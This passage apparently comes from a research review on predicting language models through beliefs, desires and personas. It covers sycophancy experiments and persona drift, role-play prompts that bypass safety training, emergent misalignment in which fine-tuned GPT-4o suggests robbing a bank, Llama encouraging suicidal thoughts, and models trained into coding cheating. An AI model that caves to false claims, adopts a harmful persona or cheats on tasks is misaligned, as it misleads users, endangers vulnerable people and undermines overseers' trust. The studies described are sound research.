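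The same change also made both models less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right. In Llama, the influence of a reliable source's correct suggestion fell by more than half, and that of a user's false suggestion fell by about a third. In Qwen, they fell by a quarter and about two fifths, respectively. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30% to 39% of the selected weights matched those from the sycophancy search. Two sycophancy searches with different examples shared 70% to 85% of their weights, while a search based on factual recall shared about 1% with the sycophancy search. So, at least in these small models, giving in to users and following reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

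The intervention had no consistent effect on flattery about a user's work or on excessive validation in personal advice. A model that agrees with false claims may therefore not praise bad poems, and a predictor shouldn't treat both behaviors as signs of the same desire.

These measurements also give a rough idea of how excessive the updates are. When a user merely stated a false belief, Llama's log-odds shifted by an average of 5.6, which would be justified only if the user were right about 99% of the time. Posttraining may exaggerate this shift, because it pushes a model's probabilities toward 0% and 100%. When users said they wanted a wrong answer to be true, or would be pleased to hear it, Llama gave in about as often as it did to ordinary suggestions and doubts, and Qwen did so more often. Belief revision can't explain this, because a wish isn't evidence about a fact.

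### Is it the objection or the answer it contains?

A user who says "You're wrong, it's Rhea" both objects and supplies an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the speech act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from the answer string. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and Tran continued each conversation in several ways from the same first answer:

| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
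|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the right answers "lost" after a correct suggestion seem to be scoring errors.)

The model adopted correct and incorrect answers at similar rates, 70% and 65%, when the user simply stated them. Telling the model it was wrong made a false answer less persuasive, which is hard to explain if the model was trying to avoid the user's disapproval. In the other models and question sets that Tran retained, supplying the correct answer also fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

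Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the string the user supplies, not the user's stance. This describes error correction well, but a bare objection, which supplies no string to copy, still made the model abandon 71 of the 119 right answers. Tran compares this effect to added randomness, because the objection makes the original answer less likely without suggesting another.

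Asking again, up to the fifth turn, fixed only two of the 81 wrong answers, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. In a related test on four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of such errors, while the best sentence without it fixed at most 12%. These errors would count as firm false beliefs by the usual test of asking repeatedly in separate conversations, yet stating the correct answer once, without evidence, could fix most of them.

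Merely mentioning an answer also influences a model's choice. When Yao and colleagues put the sentence "One of the listed options is B" before a question, it pushed models toward B between half as much and just as much as a specialist professor's endorsement did. An endorsement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" never pushed a model away from the option he named, although it is evidence against that option. A tendency to repeat strings from the prompt explains these results well, but it doesn't explain why the professor still has more effect than the stranger, an ordering that Yao and colleagues found even in base models.

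Objections that name an answer have also distorted a benchmark's results. SycEval compares objections made before and after a model answers, and reports that early objections cause more caving. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that at the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of objection, only the early objections name an answer. They ran five tests on small models in which the late objections named one too. This made the models follow the user 14 to 49 points more often, and in three of the tests late objections then caused more caving than early ones. Moving an instruction about reply format also raised caving by 19 points in one model and lowered it by 8 in another. How often a model caves under one prompt template is therefore poor evidence of a general trait.

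Tran's evidence is mostly exploratory. Most of it comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and some comes from a model with 32 billion. The models Shapira and colleagues tested are far more capable and clearly respond to more than the string, so Tran's results can't show that frontier models copy answers in the same way.

### Does the model still have the old belief?

If a model agrees only to please, some trace of its original belief should remain. Tran followed four measures of confidence through the same conversations. One was the confidence the model stated. Another was the likelihood of its answer's wording, averaged over the tokens. The third was a probe that Tran had trained on the model's internal activity to recognize correct first answers and then left unchanged. The last was the probability the model gave to "true" when Tran asked it whether its own answer was true. The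 average changes after the user's reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| User's reply | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

If all four measures reflected one belief, they should mostly rise and fall together. Instead, stated confidence fell after a correction that raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, while the probe's reading rose. The probe's reading also rose when the model kept a wrong answer, so it tracked whether an answer persisted rather than whether it was true. That pattern held on new questions only for this model and, with cleaned-up answers, for Llama-3-8B, but the disagreement among the measures was more general.

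The fourth measure gives some evidence that the model keeps its original belief when it gives in. When the model dropped a right answer for a wrong one after an objection, the probability it gave to "true" fell by an average of 0.85, so on average it must have rated its new answers no more than about 15% likely to be true. This looks like a model that says "Rhea" but rejects that answer when asked whether it is true. But only 30 answers changed in this way, and the question about truth may itself have prompted the model to reconsider.

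In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for the belief in the attention heads of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Attention heads carry information between different parts of a text. Many of the heads that were most active when a model judged a statement false were also among the most active when a user asserted something false. When Pandey turned off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with false claims 81% of the time instead of 28%, but its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

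Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway. The experiments make it unlikely that these models fail to notice the conflict, but they don't show that the models agree to win approval. An error signal during agreement also fits an agent that weighs the user's word against its own knowledge, since such an agent has to register that the two conflict and may then give the user too much weight.

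### How doubt makes a model easier to move

A rational model should give up loosely held answers more readily than firm ones. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4, in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They asked each question 50 or 100 times to see how much the answers varied, then offered the model a new wrong option and let it switch.

Models switched more often on questions they had answered inconsistently. On economics questions, the average switching rate was 10% when a model's earlier answers had been consistent and 38% when they had varied. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 29% and 40%. The economics rates were 7% and 77% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 5.5% and 22% for GPT-5.4. Plausible alternatives and expert endorsements generally increased switching too. Some switching that looks like giving in is therefore ordinary uncertainty, which a predictor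 could detect in advance by asking the question several times.

Guo and colleagues call switching "pure sycophancy" when the model's answers had not varied before. An answer that comes up 100 times in 100 tries probably has at least a 97% chance of coming up again, so giving it up is hard to justify. But the term implies that the model switched to agree with the user, and in the main experiment the user only asked the model to consider the new option, without endorsing it. The model could have switched because a new option had appeared, or because it took the request as a hint.

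Models give up firm answers more readily when a user's claim comes after the answer than when it comes before the question. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the posttrained models that Yao and colleagues tested rarely followed it on their firmest fifth of answers. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, OLMo-2 gave up all of those firm answers, and Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since evidence should move a loosely held answer more easily than a firm one. Qwen2.5, by contrast, gave up only about a quarter.

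### Which attributions survive?

Predictions fail most clearly when they assume that the model has a fixed belief and will defend it whenever it wants to be truthful. A model may abandon even a firm answer after the user's next message, and how long the answer lasts depends on the model. Assuming a general desire for the user's approval works little better. On that assumption, a model should give users more weight than experts and reply differently when its reply is hidden, but the frontier models did neither. Pleasing the user could still be a stable hidden goal, but showing that would take evidence other than these changes of answer.

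The evidence still supports a more modest attribution, that a model treats claims in its context as information and gives more weight to sources that seem reliable. This correctly predicts whom Sonnet 5 will follow when a user disagrees with a professor. It doesn't predict how much the model's answer will shift, because models also give weight to wishes, mere mentions of an answer and discredited strangers, which deserve none. Predicting that requires knowing the particular model's habits and whether the message names an answer, which means relying partly on the design stance. For small models, the best single predictor may be whether the message contains an answer string.

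Most of these experiments scored only a letter or a short phrase, so they show little about how a model would use its new answer afterward. If the chatbot has revised its belief about Saturn's moons, it should also say that Titan is smaller than Rhea, and keep saying so when a later task depends on it. A model that only copied the word "Rhea," or agreed to please the user, would not necessarily do either.

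## What happens to predictions when the model plays another character?

When a chatbot takes on a new persona, or character, predictions based on the old one's beliefs and desires can fail on many questions at once. For example, telling it to reply as a medieval astronomer may change what it says about every planet and what it seems to want, whereas talking it out of the right answer about Saturn's moons changes only that answer.

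One set of weights can produce text from many characters because the pretraining text contains many. To predict the next word of a novel or a forum argument, a network must track what each speaker knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a story completed by a base version of Claude, in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. The story works only if Linda's beliefs differ from David's. Posttraining then refines one character, the helpful Assistant, without removing the others.

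We can picture the result as a weighted average over characters:

p(reply | context) = Σ p(character | context) × p(reply | character, context)

Suppose the context makes the Assistant 95% likely and a villain 5% likely. The Assistant would give a harmful reply 1% of the time, and the villain 80% of the time. The model then gives a harmful reply about 5% of the time. If the villain's probability rises to 50%, the rate of harmful replies rises to about 40%, although neither character has changed. This weighted average describes the model's behavior and doesn't require the network to contain a list of characters.

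A user can change the shares by requesting a role, but they can also shift over a long conversation even if no one asks for one. Developers can change them by training the model further, which alters the weights and so affects every later conversation.

### The object nobody chose

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object, then answers that the object fits in one hand, isn't alive and contains no metal. The player gives up, and the chatbot says it was a candle. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say it was a bar of soap, and on another try a sponge, since all three fit its earlier answers.

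Attributing the belief "the object is a candle" to the chatbot fails here, because someone who had a candle in mind from the start would name it every time. The chatbot's claim to have chosen an object was also false. A novelist can likewise write that a character is thinking of an object without deciding which one. But the chatbot behaves as if it knows the rules, remembers its answers and wants to stay consistent with them, and attributing these states to it correctly predicts that whatever object it reveals will fit its answers.

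Shanahan and colleagues think that many characters fit the conversation so far, and that each new line rules some of them out. The model's character isn't fixed in advance, as a scripted actor's is.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested a similar game on four open-weight reasoning models. Each model had to choose a secret word and show where the guessed letters appeared in it. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal the word. In the others they asked whether the secret word was a specific word. They tried five words that fit the board, including the one the model had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed only the revealed word. Each model played 50 games and passed between 2% and 12% of them.

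Chat programs normally discard a model's private reasoning after each turn. When Baldelli and colleagues kept this reasoning in the context, the models passed 82% to 98% of the time. We can therefore attribute a belief about the secret word to a model that has a hidden record of its choice, but usually not to a model without one.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without a private record of its secret word can't play Hangman properly. If "cave" and "cape" both fit the board, a model that sees only the public conversation has the same probability of accepting the letter V whichever word is the secret. The proof assumes that the public conversation doesn't determine the word. A model that always chose "jazz" after the same opening would pass without a record, because it could work out the word again on every turn. The low scores show that these models rarely do this.

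### A requested role

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. They then averaged each model's internal activity over its replies for each role.

The roles' average activity differed mainly along one direction. The default Assistant was near one end, close to roles such as evaluator and consultant, while bards, ghosts and leviathans were near the other. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average over the other roles. The same direction exists in base models, where it mostly separates helpful human characters from others. This fits the idea that posttraining selects a character the network could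 already produce.

Predictions based on the Assistant's desires can fail when a prompt assigns the model another character. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful replies to 0.5% to 4.5% of the requests without the character and 65.3% to 88.5% with it. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity toward the Assistant end of the axis, harmful replies became much less common, and the models mostly gave harmless suggestions instead of refusing. Other people had written these prompts to defeat safety training, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary role play. But they show that someone who knows the assigned character should usually base predictions on its aims rather than the Assistant's.

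### When a description works as an instruction

A model can also take on a role when nobody has asked it to pretend. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, which tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident. The President then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist might. MASK would count the reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

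A description of a situation can lead a model to play another character because the model continues whatever text it receives. It may treat "You are guarding a secure facility" as information about its own situation, or as the opening of a story that it continues by speaking as the guard. An experimenter who describes a situation to find out what the model believes may therefore change which character answers. If the guard answers, the reply shows what the guard would say and isn't evidence that the Assistant would lie to a real president.

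Asking the model whether it is playing a part doesn't fully solve the problem, since the question itself may make the model treat the scene as fiction. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, "You can stop roleplaying now," and then asked it about itself. After the MASK prompts, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. When the prompt had stated that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually still said it was Qwen. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this lasting effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about its identity, whereas implausible scenes and open pretense led it to play a part.

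Labeling something as fiction also affects a network's internal activity. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI comes to claim it is conscious. Afterward, on questions about the AI's consciousness, the classifier tended to rate false answers as true and true ones as false. A science fiction story about a conscious language model had a much smaller effect.

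In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The classifier's readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side, which Lampinen and colleagues interpret as role-playing rather than repeated changes of belief. If they are right, looking inside the network doesn't solve the problem with testing beliefs, because the internal signal can also change with the role.

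### Drift during a long conversation

Lu and colleagues also studied conversations where nobody assigned the model a role. They had three frontier models play users, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about AI self-awareness.

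In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such behavior by moving the network's activity back to a minimum position on the axis whenever it fell below that point. This also cut harmful replies to the role-play prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The drift therefore seems to be part of the cause of the behavior.

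A long context can also change the views a model states. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after various tasks. In one task, two models each took a side and debated moral dilemmas and questions of safety. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. Reading usually had less effect. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political issues and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Some of these changes might have happened even if the researchers had asked twice with no task in between.

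The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. After the debates, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%. Claude's choices changed more often than its stated positions did. In longer persuasion tests, most changes in stated positions came early, while choices kept changing. Someone who asks a model for its view midway through a long task could therefore mispredict what it does later.

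It is hard to tell whether the model has become a different character, been persuaded, or given way as it might under pushback. Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a text's arguments and its general outlook. In a small test with three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers whether or not they blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. They conclude that the wider framing mattered more than particular information. But Grok 4 also changed 77% to 90% of its answers when it read only the most relevant sentences, so the arguments alone may have been enough to change them.

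### A change made by further training

Further training can produce a new character that appears even in a fresh conversation. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiments by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on replies containing insecure code. The models went on to give toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions. This didn't happen when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

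In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and tested it on 44 prompts that might elicit malicious replies. Training on wrong answers from any of eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank, whereas someone who knew only about that training would have expected bad advice about cars.

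Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would have written the training replies. Suppose the odds of the character being a villain rather than the Assistant start at 1 to 999, and the villain is twice as likely to write each insecure answer. Ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. But if the user asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples are no longer evidence for the villain. Models trained with such requests don't become broadly misaligned. Training isn't literally this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it would go too far to treat all fine-tuning this way, partly because posttrained models have some internal features that base models lack.

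Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a character was involved. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature. Marks and colleagues note that it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. In a model trained on insecure code, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment, which suggests that the Assistant character was still available.

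Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's replies misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors suggests that instructions and training can change a character through the same internal directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between the network's average activity in two groups of replies, which contrast in a single trait:

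v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 experiments found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and making things up. Prompts, training data and examples in the context could all shift a model's activity along these vectors.

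### What carries over from one character to another?

Lampinen and colleagues asked Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions with and without an earlier conversation in its context. In one of the conversations, an AI teaches the user about chakras and finally calls itself a god. In another, the user declares that it is opposite day and asks for false answers. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly:

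| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After consciousness | After chakras | On opposite day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 11.8% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested | 45.5% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

A predictor can usually assume that a new character will keep the model's general knowledge, unless the role gives it a reason to answer otherwise. The AI that thinks it is a god still knows that sound can't travel through empty space. A model playing opposite day must still have the same knowledge, because it needs it to give wrong answers so reliably.

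Characters also share the limits of the model's knowledge. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. If it plays a well-informed assistant, it will say that France are the champions, and no other role would give it the missing fact. Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to odd errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If the model can't do the arithmetic, it can't play a character who does it correctly, except by luck. The design stance is therefore often better for predicting what a character can't do.

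Some of the Assistant's preferences also carry over when the model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a probability exercise, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude continued the user's message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. It favored the outcome that led to the preferred task in many variants of the test, while its base model was typically close to even. The preference might belong to the network as a whole, or the Assistant's preference might have influenced how the model wrote the user's lines.

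Within a single character, attributed desires can predict the model's behavior quite well. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* tests for an intention by checking whether a model changes its advice once the intended outcome is certain. For example, a model that tells a heart attack patient to call an ambulance should suggest something else, such as aspirin, if the ambulance is already on its way. On multiple-choice versions of these tests, GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models scored nearly perfectly for helpful and harmless intentions.

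That result concerns the default Assistant, and there is less evidence about characters that users ask the model to play. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn, then asked it a harmful question. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. We could predict that difference from what we would expect a demon to want, but not from distance from the Assistant. The experiments mostly measure broad traits such as harmfulness, though, so they don't show that a character's particular beliefs and desires predict its next choice.

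### Can we predict the switch from the context?

We can often still predict what a model will do when it plays another character. Prediction is easiest when the prompt explicitly asks for a role, although small differences in wording can matter. For example, the models react differently to "You are Qwen" and "Pretend you are Qwen".

Drift is also fairly predictable. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the Assistant axis. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. The latest message mattered more than the model's previous position, so the change may be less gradual than "drift" implies. But the message depends on the earlier conversation,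 and these users were simulated.

The model's position on the axis only partly predicts what it will do. In the experiment with harmful questions, the correlation between its position and its rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The context is a better predictor of whether the model will leave the Assistant's role than of which character it will play instead.

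If further training caused the change, there may be no sign of it in the context, because the same question gets different answers before and after the training. Inspecting the network can help. Wang and colleagues could tell their misaligned models from the others by the activity of the toxic persona feature, sometimes before the models' replies showed any misalignment. Knowing the training data helps less than we might expect. When the researchers trained models in a way that led to cheating on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

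A model could also learn a rule for switching between characters that doesn't fit the aims of any of them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer as Bob when someone mentions those games and as Alice otherwise. Neither character would be lying, since Bob doesn't know what happened there. Someone who knew everything Alice and Bob believe and want would still need to know the rule to predict the answer.

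## How well do inferred beliefs predict current models?

Most of the experiments so far looked for places where belief-desire prediction fails, so they don't measure how often it works. Smolin and Wilder measured this by treating a model's belief about a case as a hidden number. They inferred the number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. If the model's answers about a patient don't reflect a single view of that patient, the inferred number will predict them badly.

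### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, a model read details such as a patient's age, weight and medical history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which hidden werewolves try to eliminate the other players, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it read the materials from a survey experiment and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

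Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model estimated how likely the event was, once as a number, once as one of five ranges, and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely." In the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Every prompt restated the whole case and had the model reason before answering, so the answers came from separate instances.

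For each yes-or-no prompt, the latent belief z determines the probability p of a "yes":

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β × log[z / (1 − z)]

Both z and p lie between 0 and 1, and α and β are constants fitted to that prompt. Since β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The formula for prompts where the model states a probability as a number assumes that the model's answers scatter around z, which puts z on the same scale as those answers.

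Suppose a screening prompt has α = 2.08 and β = 3. The model then recommends screening 11% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% of the time when z is one third, and 89% of the time when z is 0.5. The model's threshold for this prompt is one third. A larger β would make the change from "no" to "yes" more abrupt.

These restrictions matter because a flexible enough formula could encode any behavior in one number, just as Dennett could choose beliefs to fit whatever his lectern did. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and allowing more complicated curves, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

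### Three versions of one decision

Twelve of the 13 decision prompts also said when the model should act. They came in sets of three that should lead to the same choice:

| Framing | Instruction in the kidney cases |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Error costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |

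If the probability of disease is q, the bet gains 2q − (1 − q) points on average, which is positive when q is above one third. When errors are penalized instead, the average penalty is 2q for not screening and 1 − q for screening, so screening is also better when q is above one third. When the ratio is r instead of 2, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). The prompts used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

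The three versions are equivalent for an agent that cares only about the average result. A model that treats them differently might be following the instructions badly, or it might be averse to the risk in a bet.

### How accurate the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the formula's constants on about four fifths of the cases. On the rest, they inferred the latent belief from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

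For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers (R²). Both scores were much lower for less capable models and broadly followed a general ranking of model ability. In weak models, a stronger latent belief made "yes" only somewhat more likely, while strong models came closer to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold.

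The figures for some of the weaker models come from incomplete data, because the analysis dropped any case where a model did not give all 16 answers in the required format. That left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, but at least 99% of the cases in every domain for the two GPT-5.6 models.

A predictor who has seen many examples of a particular kind of decision may only have learned the model's habits. Smolin and Wilder therefore also predicted decisions in a framing or domain, or both, that they hadn't used to fit the constants. For this they used one formula for every framing:

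log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β × (log[z / (1 − z)] − log[τ / (1 − τ)])

τ is the threshold that the instruction implies. For example, the predictor might fit α and β to threshold decisions and bets about werewolves and survey experiments, then predict how the model will respond to error costs in kidney cases. It still needs some of the model's other answers about the new patient to infer z. For the most capable models, R² remained at about 0.6 to 0.8 in these tests, and the predictions ranked the "yes" decisions above the "no" decisions almost perfectly. Less capable models became much harder to predict.

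#### Is belief the only description that works?

Freedman and Toni's regression matched about 80% of models' choices using only the ratings of the two options, without inferring a belief about any unknown fact. A similar formula could probably predict many screening decisions from a patient's age and medical history, but it couldn't predict a vote in Werewolf. The rule connecting latent belief to action carries over between domains, which is a good reason to attribute beliefs to models.

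This result doesn't show that belief is the only adequate description, because we could call z a "level of suspicion" and make exactly the same predictions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. An interpretationist has less reason to deny this than a deep theorist, who would also want evidence about internal states.

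Yamin and colleagues find a similar limit mathematically. They prove that if a model's stated probabilities pass both of their tests, its behavior on those cases is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent that really holds those probabilities. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to proving it, and a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass.

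### Where the model draws the line

The fitted constants also show how strong a belief has to be before a model acts. Smolin and Wilder compared these thresholds with the ones the models were instructed to use. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its thresholds barely depended on the framing. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed the instructions less well, and their thresholds differed between supposedly equivalent prompts. Models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to take the same action under another framing.

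When a model refuses a bet that its stated probability seems to support, it may therefore be applying a higher threshold to bets. To predict a weaker model's decisions, we need to learn its threshold for each framing, but for GPT-5.6 Terra the threshold given in the instruction is a good starting point.

Yamin and colleagues found a similar difference when they reworded requests for a probability. In one version, they told models that their estimates would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's estimates differed between the two versions by about as much as they varied across repeats of one version. Llama 4 Scout's estimates differed by much more.

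### What one stated probability is worth

Putting 16 prompts to a model is impractical for most users, but just asking it for a probability is often almost as informative. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's test, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

That percentage measures improvement over chance, not the share of decisions that the stated probability predicts correctly. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the improvement over the chance level of 0.50. In weak models, the latent belief predicted the model's decisions less well, and the stated probability was a much poorer summary of that belief.

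### Do separate runs share a belief?

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a belief depends on the particular conversation by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They sampled five separate passages of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. The reasoning prompt didn't ask for a number, so that the model wouldn't repeat one it had already given.

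About half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the reasoning passages. Suppose a model reasons twice about the same Werewolf player. In one passage it focuses on an evasive answer, and its estimates are then around 60%. In the other it finds an innocent explanation, and its estimates are around 40%. The estimates differ systematically even though the case is the same. The figure covers only variation within a case, so it doesn't mean that half of all differences in a model's estimates are due to chance differences in reasoning.

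A second experiment used 20 reasoning passages per case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each one. Answers that followed the same passage usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages, sometimes by a large margin. But answers from different passages still helped with prediction, so it makes sense to attribute some beliefs to the model, shared across instances, and others to the individual instance. These two models are less capable than the GPT-5.6 models, and Smolin and Wilder didn't run the branching test on the stronger ones.

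### How stable is a belief?

Two beliefs can look equally strong and yet differ in how well they survive new information. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this difference by asking how a belief fares alongside the other statements that a model doesn't reject. They define the graded stability of a belief P as

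γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for counting something as a belief. The statements x include everything else in the test set that the model believes or leaves undecided.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a model believes that Oslo is in Norway. We add four other statements, one at a time. The probability that Oslo is in Norway stays at 0.95 given that Paris is in France, but is 0.93 given that Surat is in India, 0.70 given a statement about an invented city, and 0.20 given that Oslo is in Sweden, which the model hasn't ruled out. The probability stays above the threshold in three of the four cases, so the belief's stability is 0.75. A belief about Paris could start with the same probability and stay above the threshold in every case.

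Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities in 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using probes that classify statements as true, false or neither from a model's internal activity. To estimate the conditional probabilities, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P." Typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicine uses and 0.74 for word meanings. Another way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave much higher scores, so the rankings of beliefs are more meaningful than the exact values.

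The probability a model assigned to a statement typically accounted for less than half of the variation in how stable its belief was. Larger models didn't have consistently more stable beliefs, whereas in Smolin and Wilder's test, more capable models were easier to predict.

To connect stability with behavior, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times. After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved, in either direction.

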